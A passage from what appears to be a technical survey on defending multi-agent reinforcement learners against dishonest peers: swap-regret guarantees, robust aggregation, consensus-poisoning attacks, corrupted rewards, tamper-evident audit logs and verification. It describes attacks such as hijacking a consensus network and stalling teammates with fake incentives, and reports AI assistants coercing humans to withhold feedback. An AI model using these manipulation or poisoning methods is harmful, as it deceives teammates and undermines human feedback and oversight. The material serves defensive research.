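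Recipients with only two actions don't need these methods. Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) that with two actions, low regret already implies low swap regret. Swap regret adds only one comparison, in which the learner exchanges the two actions in every round. The gain from this exchange is the sum of the gains from always playing the first action and from always playing the second. If neither gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds, their sum doesn't either.

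This applies to a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and roughly to the agent at the lever in the one-sided Escape Room, which also had only two actions. That agent would have earned more by standing still, so even its ordinary regret was growing. The same is true of the exploited agent in Chelărescu's game. Neither agent needed a swap-regret guarantee, because any recipient with a working no-regret guarantee would have left the lever.

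### Holding the sender to a fixed contract

The *Stackelberg value* is the most a sender can earn per round by committing to one contract when the recipient responds as well as it can. In the effort example it is 1/3. Deng and colleagues proved that against a learner with no swap regret, a sender's average earnings can't stay above the Stackelberg value in the long run, even if the sender changes its payments from round to round.

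The effort example shows why. If the recipient has no swap regret, each level of effort it chooses must be close to the best response to the average payment in the rounds where it chose that level. In the rounds of moderate effort, the recipient's average share must therefore be at least about 1/3. The sender keeps at most about 2/3 of a success half the time, or 1/3 per round. In the rounds of high effort, the average share must be at least about 2/3, which again leaves the sender at most about 1/3 per round. Rounds without effort bring the sender nothing, so its average over the whole game is also at most about 1/3 per round. The sender can still pay first and withdraw later, but it no longer profits from doing so.

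A weaker property would not be enough in general. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows how to construct, for any learner with swap regret R, a game in which the sender earns R/2 more than the Stackelberg value.

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, worked out how quickly the protection takes hold. If no payment exceeds P, the sender's average earnings over T rounds are at most

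U* + (P/G) · SR_T/T

where U* is the Stackelberg value. G measures how decisively the sender can favour each action: for every action, there must be some contract that makes it better for the recipient than all others by at least G. The bound requires T to be large enough that SR_T/T is below G. It holds even if the sender knows the recipient's algorithm and sees its current probabilities before choosing a contract. A lower inbound cap reduces P and so tightens the bound, unless it also shrinks G by leaving too little room to make some action worthwhile.

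With payments of at most 1, G in the effort example is 1/12, because moderate effort can never beat both alternatives by more than that, so P/G is 12. Lin and Chen give the swap regret of standard algorithms as of order |A|·√T when there are no extra signals to respond to, where |A| is the number of actions. With three actions and ignoring constants, the bound on the sender's extra profit is 36/√T per round. This bound falls below the sender's gain from the free-fall contract, 1/12, only after about 190,000 rounds. Working through the example directly gives a factor of 2 instead of 12, which lowers this to about 5,000 rounds.

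Protection takes longest when a mistake lowers the learner's payoff only a little but earns the sender a lot. The 2026 survey gives a game in which the wrong action lowers the learner's payoff by ε and raises the sender's by 1, so each unit of the learner's swap regret earns the sender 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, the learner's swap regret must be a hundred times lower than if ε were 1 to limit the sender to the same profit.

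### What the protection costs

Holding the sender to its best fixed contract does not guarantee the recipient a fair share. In the effort example, a fixed share of 1/3 leaves the recipient with nothing, as the free fall does. A recipient can even lose by being harder to exploit. Guruganesh and colleagues found a range of contract problems in which the sender's best changing contract leaves both sides much better off than its best fixed one. The recipient benefits only if it uses a mean-based algorithm, because the sender has no reason to depart from the fixed contract against a learner with no swap regret.

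In *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2026) found that no-swap-regret algorithms of the Blum and Mansour type also learn more slowly. With N actions, they are roughly N times slower at first because they divide each round's feedback among N learners. The paper reports 100 simulations, each of 1,000 rounds, of Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. When they agree, the player who prefers that option scores 1 and the other scores 0.1. A multiplicative-weights player averaged 0.70 per round against a no-swap-regret player, which averaged 0.36. The multiplicative-weights player learned faster and settled on its favourite option first, and the other player adapted to that choice.

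Raising the slower player's learning rate nearly removed the gap, leaving 0.53 and 0.55. But the same correction was too large in auctions with about 20 possible bids, where it made the no-swap-regret players learn faster than their rivals. A recipient in the Escape Room has only three actions, so the delay there should be modest, but a fast sender can still exploit a slow recipient by settling into the better role first.

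### Several recipients

With more than one recipient, a sender can profit from changing its behaviour even if no recipient has swap regret. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* in which a sender and two recipients each choose 0 or 1. A recipient earns 1 if it matches the sender, and the sender earns 1 if the recipients choose different numbers. Both recipients use Blum and Mansour's algorithm.

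If the sender alternates between 0 and 1, neither option gains a lead, so the recipients keep choosing almost at random and disagree half the time. If the sender draws its choice at random with fixed odds, chance alone soon puts one option ahead. Both recipients then lean the same way and disagree less often. Alternating therefore beats every fixed strategy. Collina and colleagues prove an advantage of only about 0.00001 per round, though a rough calculation from their formulas puts the actual figure nearer 0.015. The example matters mainly because it rules out a general guarantee.

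They also designed algorithms that do protect a group. The target is the set of outcomes in which every recipient responds optimally to the other recipients and to some fixed strategy of the sender, plus all mixtures of those outcomes. The recipients track how far actual play has strayed from this set. In each round, they compute a Nash equilibrium of an artificial game in which the sender tries to widen the gap, and they play their parts in it. After T rounds, average play is within √(2/T) of the set, whatever the sender does.

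This requires every recipient to know the others' payoffs and to see the sender's actions. It also requires computing a new equilibrium every round, which can take impractically long in large games. Collina and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can avoid this difficulty in all games, unless computing Nash equilibria is much easier than complexity theorists believe. For three or four agents with three actions each, the computation should be manageable.

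A dishonest agent might pose as one of the protected recipients. Collina and colleagues therefore have each recipient compare its earnings with what it predicts it would earn if the others followed the plan. If the difference is too large to be chance, the recipient permanently switches to its own no-swap-regret algorithm. A dishonest member can thus end the joint protection, but the honest ones keep their individual guarantees. To make the comparison, each recipient must choose at random in a fraction T^(−1/4) of the T rounds, or about 3% when T is a million, so this defence also includes a small exploration floor.

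### Games with several steps

Most of these guarantees concern one simple game, repeated many times, with a short, known list of actions. In the five-step Escape Room, even an agent that ignored its observations would have 3⁵ = 243 possible plans, and Blum and Mansour's method would need a separate learner for each.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, found a way around this for two-player games, including those in which players move several times in sequence. They defined a variant called profile swap regret and proved that keeping it low is both necessary and sufficient to stop an opponent from profiting by manipulation. Their algorithm limits the opponent's total extra gain to order √(dT), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the game. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the game,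 but the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the game's length.

Results for Markov games, the usual model of multi-agent reinforcement learning, are less encouraging. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that, against arbitrary opponents, even ordinary regret must grow exponentially with episode length. If this exponential factor doubled with each step, it would be 32 for the Escape Room and about 10¹⁵ for a 50-step episode of Cleanup. Researchers who design contracts for such games can avoid the problem by assuming that the sender acts in good faith. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for instance, the agent expects the sender to stick to its payment policy in every future state, which rules out withdrawal by assumption.

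### Payments that cost the sender nothing

The contract results also assume that the sender bears the expense of its payments, which a dishonest LIO sender can avoid. It can then offer the constant incentive of 50 in the Escape Room indefinitely, with no need to withdraw it. Even a recipient with no swap regret will stall, because stalling is the best response to the rewards it counts. The guarantee limits the sender to what its best fixed contract would achieve, but if payments are free, that contract may already achieve all the sabotage the sender wants. Zero-sum gifting would restore the assumption that payments are an expense, at least for a sender that seeks private gain.

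Low swap regret also does not protect a recipient whose information about rewards is false. If another agent misreports a reward, as a dishonest neighbour could in DRIVE, the recipient calculates its regret from the wrong numbers. It may then calculate that it has no swap regret when its swap regret under the true rewards is high. Preventing this requires a separate guarantee for learning from corrupted rewards.

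## Checking and combining signals from many senders

A recipient with several senders can guard against false rewards by checking that each message comes from the agent named on it and by comparing what different agents send.

### What authentication establishes

To authenticate a message, the sender computes a short tag from the message and a secret key, and attaches it. If an outsider invents a message or changes a digit of a genuine one, the tag doesn't match and the recipient rejects the message. But if an outsider records a genuine message and sends it again, the tag still matches. A replayed incentive of 2 for pulling the lever would be accepted, even at a step when the sender had paid nothing. Senders therefore number their messages, so the recipient can discard any number it has already seen and notice a gap when a message is lost or blocked. The tag has to cover the number, the step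 and the recipient's name as well as the amount, or an attacker could pass one agent's incentive on to another.

When agents sign and number their messages, the recipient knows who sent which incentive and counts each one once. Comparisons between senders depend on this authentication, which stops an attacker from submitting values in other agents' names. A dishonest member of the group can still sign a false value, but if it sends two neighbours different values under the same number, its signatures prove that it lied to anyone who sees both messages.

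### Four ways to combine five values

Suppose five agents report what they think pulling the lever is worth, and their honest answers are 1, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 2. Then the agent with 1.5 sends 50 instead, and later the agent with 1.4 also sends 50. The trimmed mean below drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

| Rule | All honest | One sends 50 | Two send 50 | Dishonest senders tolerated among n |
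|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7.5 | 56 | 104.6 | none |
| Mean | 1.5 | 11.2 | 20.9 | none |
| Trimmed mean | 1.5 | 1.67 | 17.9 | H, if it drops H values at each end and n is above 2H |
| Median | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 | fewer than n/2 |

A single liar can shift the sum or the mean by any amount. The median and the trimmed mean stay within the range of the honest values as long as the number of liars is within the limit. Unlike an inbound cap, they don't require the designer to know the scale of the task's rewards, because the honest senders' values already reflect it.

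Neither rule protects against false values within the honest range. A dishonest agent that sends 2 instead of 50 still shifts the median to 1.6 and the trimmed mean to 1.67, and its value doesn't stand out. Both rules also need at least three senders. With only two, the receiver can tell from a disagreement that something is wrong, but not which sender is at fault.

### When the honest sender is the outlier

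Robust averages assume that honest senders report roughly the same quantity, but honest senders often have reason to send different incentives. In ER(4,3), three agents pull the lever and the fourth collects 10 at the door. Only the fourth gains from the pulls, so only it has reason to reward them. Each agent at the lever receives 2 from the agent at the door and 0 from each of the other two. The median and the trimmed mean of these incentives are both 0, and the mean is 0.67, all less than the penalty of 1 for pulling. The sum is 2, so it is the only one of the four rules that sustains cooperation, but it gives no protection against senders who lie.

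Combining reports would be safer if limited to questions that have one answer for everybody, such as whether the door opened or what the team earned on average. An unusual incentive could then prompt a closer look instead of being dropped automatically. In the Escape Room, for example, the agent at the door has an obvious motive to pay 2, since it collects 10, but no agent has a similar motive to pay 50, because none can gain that much from anything another agent does.

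### One agent that refuses to average

In some cooperative learning methods, agents jointly estimate the team's average reward, a quantity on which honest agents should agree. Each agent observes only its own reward but learns to maximise the average. It keeps one estimate of the team's reward and another of the team's future return, adjusts both after each step to fit its own reward, and sends their parameters to its neighbours. It then replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'. Repeated averaging spreads information about everyone's rewards without agents disclosing the rewards themselves.

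Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, showed that one agent can take over a network whose agents average their parameters by skipping the averaging step itself. It learns only from its own reward, which it may make up, and still sends out its parameters. The other agents keep including those parameters in their averages, so their own move towards the attacker's. For example, if two honest agents start at 0, the attacker stays at 50 and each honest agent takes the plain average of all three values every round, the honest agents reach 16.7 after one round, 27.8 after two and 49.1 after ten.

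The honest agents use their own rewards to correct their estimates at each step, but these corrections shrink towards zero over training while the averaging stays at full strength, so their rewards have less and less influence. Figura and colleagues proved that every agent's estimates converge to those the attacker would have reached alone, and that the agents' policies then converge to a local optimum of the attacker's objective, up to the accuracy of the estimates. The proof assumes a single attacker, linear estimates, bounded rewards and a network that is connected on average.

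They also ran the attack with neural networks on a six-by-six grid, where five agents had to reach their own target squares without colliding. After 200 episodes, all five reached their targets when there was no attacker, but only the attacker reached its target when there was one. The attacker can report its own reward function accurately and need not send any extreme values, so neither authentication nor a limit on the size of the values would stop it.

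### Trimming what the neighbours send

An obvious repair, replacing the average with a trimmed mean for each parameter, can fail. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in state 0, and of −3, −2 and −1 in state 1, and the two states are equally likely. Each agent models the average reward as a + b·s, where s is the state, so the correct values are a = 2 and b = −4. An attacker always sends a = 5 and b = −10.

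Trimming removes the attacker's 5 as the highest value of a, but it also removes the lowest honest value, so a drifts upwards. For the same reason, b drifts downwards. The updates give a = 3.5 and b = −6. Although every parameter was combined using a robust average, the agents then expect an average of 3.5 in state 0, where no honest agent receives more than 3.

Figura and colleagues therefore trim predictions instead of parameters:

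1. Each agent updates its parameters to fit its own reward and sends them to its neighbours.
2. From each neighbour's parameters, the recipient works out a single number, namely how far that neighbour would correct the prediction for the current state.
3. It discards up to H corrections above its own and up to H below.
4. It averages the rest and adjusts all its parameters together by that amount.

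The attacker now influences only the size of one correction and can't push a and b in different directions. In the example, if the agents weight the remaining corrections equally, the estimate for state 0 settles between 2 and 2.5, which is still biased but inside the honest range. Methods that completely remove an attacker's influence on whole parameter vectors would need a number of honest agents that grows with the number of parameters, which is too many for a neural network.

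The guarantee covers at most H *Byzantine* agents, which may act however they like and send anything, including different values to different neighbours. It also requires the network to be (2H+1)-robust, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent that receives messages from 2H+1 or more agents outside its group. Even a fully connected network needs at least 4H+1 agents to meet this condition. Protection against one attacker therefore takes at least five agents, because four can be split into two pairs in which each agent hears from only two outsiders instead of the required three. None of the Escape Room teams in the PIMbot studies had five agents or more.

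All agents must also observe the full state and everyone's actions, and the attackers' policies must eventually stop changing. Under these conditions, the honest agents' policies converge to the neighbourhood of a local optimum for the honest team. The neighbourhood grows with the differences between honest agents' rewards and shrinks to a point if their rewards are identical. The guarantee would be loose in the Escape Room, where a success gives one agent 10 and another −1. It also covers only communication, so the honest agents learn to do as well as they can given what the attacker does. In ER(4,3), an attacker that stands still makes success impossible.

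Figura and colleagues trained five agents on a similar grid for 10,000 episodes with five random seeds. They used neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. They tested three attackers: one that ignored its neighbours, one that sent constant parameters, and one that trained its messages to minimise the others' rewards. Without trimming, the honest agents did badly against all three. With H = 1, they learned near-optimal policies each time, and trimming had almost no effect on performance when there was no attacker. The experiments compare trimming only with no trimming, so they don't show how much better the new method is than ordinary trimmed means.

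### Agreeing on the size of rewards

Peer-reward protocols have so far used averaging but not trimming. In MATE, agents reward and respond to each other with tokens of a fixed size, which someone has to choose. In *MEDIATE*, Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024) let the agents choose it. The researchers first tested unequal tokens in the Coin Game, where each agent should collect only coins of its own colour because taking another agent's coin hurts that agent. Two agents cooperated best when both used tokens of 1 or both used tokens of 2. Cooperation fell when one used 1 and the other 2, and it fell further as the gap widened. The agent with the larger token had more influence over its partner.

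In MEDIATE, each agent adjusts its proposed token as its estimate of future reward changes, and the group then averages the proposals without revealing them. Each agent splits its proposal into random-looking shares that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each neighbour. Each agent then adds up the shares it holds and announces the total. These totals add up to the sum of all the proposals, but no single share reveals any agent's proposal. In a six-agent Coin Game, agents that adjusted their tokens without this agreement collected their own colour 18% of the time, barely above the 16% for agents without incentives. The two versions with agreement reached 41% and 50%, though results varied widely between the eight runs.

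MEDIATE takes a plain mean of the agents' proposals, so one dishonest agent can move the result as far as it likes. If five agents propose 1 and the sixth proposes 50, the mean is about 9.2. Secrecy makes this worse, because an agent that sees only shares can't tell which proposal was extreme and discard it. An attacker that waits for the other totals before announcing its own can choose the average exactly. It can also announce different totals to different agents, leaving them with unequal tokens. Altmann and colleagues believe the design should withstand defectors but write that tests with adversaries would be helpful.

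### Who has to comply in DRIVE

DRIVE, the later protocol in which agents exchange reward differences, includes an analysis of non-compliance. An agent whose last step went at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours as a request. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported reward, and the requester adds the lowest reply to its own reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector that reports 0 to a partner averaging −3 therefore ends up with an adjusted reward of −3 instead of 0.

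A defector escapes this penalty if nobody sends it a truthful reply. Altmann and colleagues conclude that the protocol penalises defectors exactly when the compliant agents form a *dominating set* of the communication graph. In the usual definition, every agent either belongs to such a set or has a neighbour in it. Their formula is stricter and requires every agent, including the compliant ones, to have a compliant neighbour, since no agent replies to its own request. Four agents in a row, A–B–C–D, show the difference. The table lists who replies truthfully to each defector:

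| Compliant agents | A defects | B defects | C defects | D defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | B | C | B | C |
| A and D | nobody | A | D | nobody |

Both pairs are dominating sets in the usual sense, but only the pair B and C satisfies the formula. If A follows the protocol and defects in the game, its only neighbour, B, doesn't reply.

Even the stricter condition guarantees only that someone replies. The reply lowers the defector's reward only if the defector has sent a request and the neighbour that replies is doing worse than the defector. Altmann and colleagues argue that an agent which withholds requests gains no stable advantage because it forgoes the benefits of the exchange. But in their own payoff comparison, a defector gets 0 if it stays silent and −3 if it complies, so an agent that intends to defect does better by staying silent. They acknowledge that no scheme built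 on self-reported signals can punish agents that defect and stay silent.

DRIVE uses the lowest reply, so it can cope with missing replies as long as one truthful neighbour answers, but a single liar can control the result. Suppose six fully connected agents all cooperate for −1 each, and one of them answers a request with −50. The requester ignores the four honest replies of 0 and learns from a reward of −51 for cooperating. Taking the median would discard the lie, but it would also discard a complaint from a single victim. For example, if one exploited neighbour replies −3 and four unaffected ones reply 0, the median is 0. As with the lone payer in the Escape Room, a rule that protects against one dishonest agent also ignores an honest agent who is the only one with a complaint. DRIVE's analysis of compliance is theoretical, and its experiments vary the rewards but not the agents' honesty.

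### Why a lone learner can't tell true reward from false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that, without further assumptions, a recipient with no other senders to consult cannot learn from experience which rewards are genuine. In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function determines what reward the agent observes there. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The robot cannot tell from the rewards it observes whether the shower reward is false or the reward for baking cakes is.

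The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent must behave identically in both. If it earns a true total of G over t steps in one, it earns t − G in the other, so it can't do well in both. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy. A recipient that sees only a total of 50 for standing still has a similar problem, since the payment could come from a saboteur or from a sender that really wants it to stand still.

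Knowing that corruption is rare is not enough to protect an agent. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases in which at most two states are corrupt and high rewards are common, yet an agent that reasons explicitly about corruption still does almost as badly as possible. With ten suspect states, it can lose 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1.

If an agent can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state, it has no second observation to check for corruption. Suppose there are two states, at most one is corrupt, and the agent observes a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also both be 0 or both be 1. If the agent can also observe each state's reward from the other state, and the observations from both states show 0 and 1, then those must be the true rewards, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

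In general, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of a state in finite expected time, either by observing it from more than 2q states and taking the majority or by observing it from a single state that it knows to be safe. Its average regret per step then falls to zero. With senders in place of states, 2q + 1 reports can outvote q liars, the same threshold as for the median. The theorem also assumes that all uncorrupted observations of a state agree, which holds for reports on whether the door opened but not for incentives from agents with different interests. Environment reward can serve as the safe source in the threat model used here, since the attacker can't tamper with it, but it doesn't show whether an incentive is honest.

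### Manipulating the people who give feedback

The extra views that Everitt and colleagues have in mind come largely from people, for instance from a supervisor's careful evaluations or from watching an expert act. But agents can influence those people. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) considers AI assistants that learn their rewards from what humans say or do. An assistant with an incentive to change another assistant's behaviour can pressure the human the other learns from. No message between the assistants is false, so checks on the incentive channel would find nothing.

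In one example, two teams, each with one human and one assistant, make two types of vaccine. A human with preference θ values N₁ doses of type one and N₂ of type two at θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂. The humans say which type they prefer, and the assistants then make either 90 doses of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the other team's human withholds truthful feedback. That human does best to give in, so their own assistant never learns what they want.

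Ward and colleagues propose a *shared value prior*, an assumption built into the assistants that all humans want similar things. In the example, they assume the two values of θ differ by less than 1/18, a bound that follows from the payoffs. Fifty doses of each type are always worth 50, while 90 doses of type one are worth 90θ, which exceeds 50 only if θ is above 5/9, or 1/2 + 1/18. If the humans name different types, one θ is above 1/2 and the other below, so both lie within 1/18 of 1/2 and the even mix is better for both teams. The would-be manipulator now needs the other human's honest answer to choose well for their own team, and a threat would make that answer uninformative.

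The protection works only if the potential manipulator holds this assumption, so like LIO's limit on outgoing incentives, it restrains only agents whose designers choose to include it. Ward and colleagues argue that designers have a selfish reason to do so, because their assistants learn more from watching more people. But they point out that the assumption may be false, that influencing someone may be worth more than observing them, and that an assistant might interrogate the other human to extract information. They illustrate the proposal with this one worked example and report no experiments.

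In a longer post under the same title, Ward (2022) adds a result similar to the mirror-world argument. If a manipulator can make a person behave in any way it likes, and its choice of behaviour doesn't depend on what the person wants, observers learn nothing about the person's preferences from that behaviour. This holds even if no manipulation takes place, as long as observers can't rule it out.

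Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment that the benefit of the shared value prior is temporary at best. Once the assistant has learned all it can about its own reward, it gains nothing from the other human's answers and can start manipulating. Shah was also wary of building in an assumption that may be false, especially for a temporary benefit. Ward largely agreed and suggested keeping the assistant uncertain for longer, for example by modelling human preferences as changing over time.

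## Central audit of reward flows

A recipient sees only the incentives that reach it, so it can't tell whether a sender treats other agents the same way, or whether the whole team has done worse since that sender changed its behaviour. An auditor that receives every agent's records can check both. Li and colleagues recommend an auditor that would work from a log of policies, incentive transfers and critical actions, during training and afterwards, but they give no design. There appear to be no published tests of audits on learners that reward each other, so the evidence comes from record-keeping for AI agents, bandit theory, the economics of inspection and the training of language models.

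### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

For each incentive, the log must record the step, the sender, the recipient, the amount and the action the recipient had just taken. To audit policies as well, the auditor needs regular copies of the agents' network weights.

The basic tool is a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes. In a hash chain, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If somebody later changes a recorded incentive from 50 to 2, the hash of that entry no longer matches the copy in the next one. But the last entry has no next entry to check it against, and whoever keeps the log can rewrite earlier entries and recompute all the later hashes so that they match. The log keeper therefore has to give hashes to somebody else at regular intervals.

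In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built such a log for AI agents. Their recorder groups entries into batches of 100 and combines each batch's hashes in pairs, repeating until one hash is left (a structure called a Merkle tree). It then publishes to a public blockchain a hash that covers this batch and all earlier ones. They tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only the edit and the deletion of the final entry. Adding the batches exposed those too. Only the published hashes exposed a *fork*, in which the log keeper shows different people two histories that are each consistent.

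A Merkle tree also allows a short proof that an entry is in the log. In a batch of 100 entries, the proof takes seven hashes. According to *Right to History* (2026), a proof of about 3 kilobytes is enough for a log of 80 million events.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' system used a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record an entry, and they estimated that publishing the hashes would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries. LIO needs at most 100,000 steps to master ER(2,1). With one entry per step, the log would take up about 51 megabytes and add about five seconds to training, so the time, storage and money needed to keep records are no obstacle.

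### Incentives that never reach the log

An unaltered log can still be incomplete or false. Crosby and Wallach point out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that these methods protect only the events recorded before the log keeper became dishonest. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) reports an experiment in which other researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the records of AI agents. A hash chain over the agent software's own log exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

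The incentive channel could keep the outside log if every incentive had to pass through it. If agents send incentives directly, the sender and the recipient can each record the amount, and the auditor can compare the two records. Recipients could also refuse to learn from any incentive without proof that it was logged. A sender would then gain nothing by leaving an incentive out of the log, because honest recipients would ignore it.

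### What the amounts reveal

An auditor with complete records can check that each recipient counted the incentives it was sent, and can add up each sender's incentives. In the Escape Room, even a crude check on totals would expose the constant incentive of 50, because it can add up to 250 per episode, while an honest sender's total is at most 10.

In a stricter check, the auditor tests whether transfers balance. Under zero-sum gifting, gifts cancel out across the group, so the agents' returns must add up to the total environment reward. If they add up to more, some agent has received a gift that was not deducted from a sender's reward. Standard LIO, by design, does not deduct incentives from the sender's reward, so the auditor can test for balance only if the designer first adds that deduction.

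Li and colleagues also suggest watching the variance of incentives, but variance is hard to interpret. Suppose an honest sender gives 2 for pulling the lever and 0 for anything else. While the recipient pulls half the time, the variance is 1. Once the recipient always pulls, the sender gives 2 every time and the variance is 0, the same as for an attacker who sends a constant 2. Comparing the incentives for different actions is more informative, but it requires a recipient that still explores.

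A fall in the team's welfare is also an unreliable sign of an attack, because honest LIO teams sometimes get worse for a while and some attacks don't reduce welfare.

### Genuine payments with a bad purpose

Even when a log shows that an incentive of 2 for standing still was genuine, correctly signed and within every limit, an auditor can't tell from it whether the sender wanted to stall the team or had not yet learned what to reward. Honest LIO senders sometimes reward the wrong actions, so an auditor that treated every such incentive as an attack would accuse honest agents.

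Zhao argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent unless it specifies a policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim, who writes those records, and a rule for deciding. "No sender tries to sabotage the team" fails this test. "No sender gave the same incentive for every action over any 100 episodes" could pass, although an attacker could evade that rule by varying its incentives slightly. Zhao also points out that one authenticated violation refutes a claim that all transfers followed a rule, but confirming the claim requires evidence that no transfer is missing. If the necessary records are missing, the right verdict is that the claim is undecidable.

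### Undoing the damage

Reversing a payment doesn't undo what the recipient learned from it. A policy-gradient learner has already changed its weights, and later updates build on that change. The auditor would have to restore a copy of the policy from before the manipulation, and probably restore the other agents too, since they adapted to the manipulated one. A recipient that keeps separate estimates for each sender is easier to repair, because it can delete its estimates for the dishonest sender and keep the rest. Its estimates of the environment may still be out of date if the attack changed how other agents behaved.

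Excluding the attacker would make success impossible in games that need every agent, such as ER(2,1). It may be better to close the attacker's incentive channel but keep the attacker in the game, though it can still refuse to move. Li and colleagues suggest falling back on a cooperative baseline, but the designer must have already trained a policy that doesn't depend on the attacker's help.

### How many true rewards a learner has to see

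Under favourable conditions, a bandit learner can keep its regret low by auditing only a small fraction of its rewards, although auditing all of them would be safest. Rangi and colleagues studied a learner that can request *verification*, which reveals the true reward of the current round. The attacker can alter every unverified reward, with no limit on the total alteration. Rangi and colleagues proved that order log T verifications over T rounds are both necessary and sufficient to keep regret at the usual order of log T.

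Their simpler algorithm, Secure-ETC (for "explore then commit"), works as follows:

1. It tries the arms and verifies every reward.
2. It continues until it can name the best arm with at most a 1/T chance of error.
3. It pulls that arm for the remaining rounds and ignores all further rewards.

The learner sees only true rewards in the first two steps and no longer uses rewards in the third, so the attacker can't affect any of them. A wrong choice could add up to T to the regret, but it has probability 1/T, so it adds at most 1 to the expected regret.

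Suppose there are two arms with average rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, and a million rounds. If the learner knew that the gap was 0.2, it could pull each arm n times and choose the one with the higher average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits the chance of choosing wrongly to

e^(−n · 0.2²)

Setting this to one in a million gives n = 346. That makes 692 verifications in total, or 0.07% of the rounds. The 346 pulls of the worse arm add about 69 to the regret. A learner that doesn't know the gap needs more verifications, but their number still grows only as log T.

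Rangi and colleagues' second algorithm, Secure-UCB, decides round by round what to verify:

1. It pulls each arm once and verifies the rewards.
2. It then gives each arm a score, its average verified reward plus √(400 · log T / N), where N is the number of verified rewards from that arm, and pulls the arm with the highest score.
3. It makes a cautious estimate of the gap, subtracting the highest plausible average of the closest rival from the lowest plausible average of the leading arm. If the result is negative, it uses 0.
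4. It verifies the reward if N is at most 1200 · log T / gap². Otherwise it ignores the reward.

While the estimated gap is 0, the limit in the last step is infinite, so the algorithm verifies every reward. An ignored reward doesn't change any of the scores, so the same arm has the highest score again in the next round. Secure-UCB therefore also ends by committing to one arm.

The large constants matter in practice. In the example with averages of 0.7 and 0.5, Secure-UCB would verify about 664,000 of the million rounds, even if the verified averages were exactly right. Over a billion rounds, it would verify about a million, or 0.1%. Learners that train for 100,000 steps would benefit little from the guarantee.

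The theorem also assumes that verification reveals the true reward, but an audit log of incentives records only what a sender sent. If the recipient treated its environment reward as the true reward, the algorithms would protect it from fake incentives but also make it ignore honest ones. Rangi and colleagues mention a weaker kind of verification, in which the learner finds out only whether somebody altered a reward. They leave this and the extension to reinforcement learning to future work.

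Committing permanently is also risky when the sender can change its behaviour. A recipient that settled on the lever after verified, honest payments would ignore later news that the payments had stopped.

### A fixed number of checks

The picture is worse if the learner has a fixed budget of B verifications and the attacker has no limit. For the hardest rewards, Rangi and colleagues proved that regret must be at least of order

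T · √(K/B)

where K is the number of arms. Getting back to √(KT), the normal order for the hardest problems, would require B to grow in proportion to T. The earlier result needs only log T verifications because it takes the gap between the arms as fixed and lets the learner verify until it finds the gap. A fixed budget can run out first.

With a million rounds, two arms and 10,000 verifications, the hardest gap is about √(2/10,000), or 0.014. By the same calculation as before, telling apart two arms with that gap takes about 69,000 verified pulls of each. Ignoring constants, regret is about 14,000, compared with about 1,400 if nobody tampers with the rewards.

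A limited budget helps more against a limited attacker. Rangi and colleagues' Secure-BARBAR first verifies B/K pulls of each arm. It then runs the BARBAR algorithm on unverified rewards, but if an arm's average in some epoch strays too far from its verified average, Secure-BARBAR moves it back to the edge of a permitted range. With 5,000 verified pulls per arm and a 1% allowance for error, that range extends about 0.023 either side of the verified average, plus a sixteenth of the estimated gap. The regret due to corruption is, up to logarithmic factors and the number of arms, of order

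min(C, T/√B)

where C is the corruption budget. In the example, T/√B is 10,000. An attacker with a budget of 200,000 can therefore cause regret of about 10,000 instead of 200,000, while against an attacker with a budget of 2,000 the verifications don't improve the bound. The proof also contains a term of up to B for regret during the verified pulls, which the stated bound leaves out. Against a weak attacker, verification could thus do more harm than the attack.

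This guarantee, like BARBAR's, doesn't cover attackers that wait for the learner's draw, as LIO senders can. Rangi and colleagues outline a similar result for such attackers, but it requires the learner to know C in advance.

### Random inspection as a deterrent

An auditor that can't check everything may still make cheating unprofitable. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain against the chance and size of the punishment. If cheating gains g, an audit happens with probability p and the penalty is F, cheating doesn't pay when

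p · F > g

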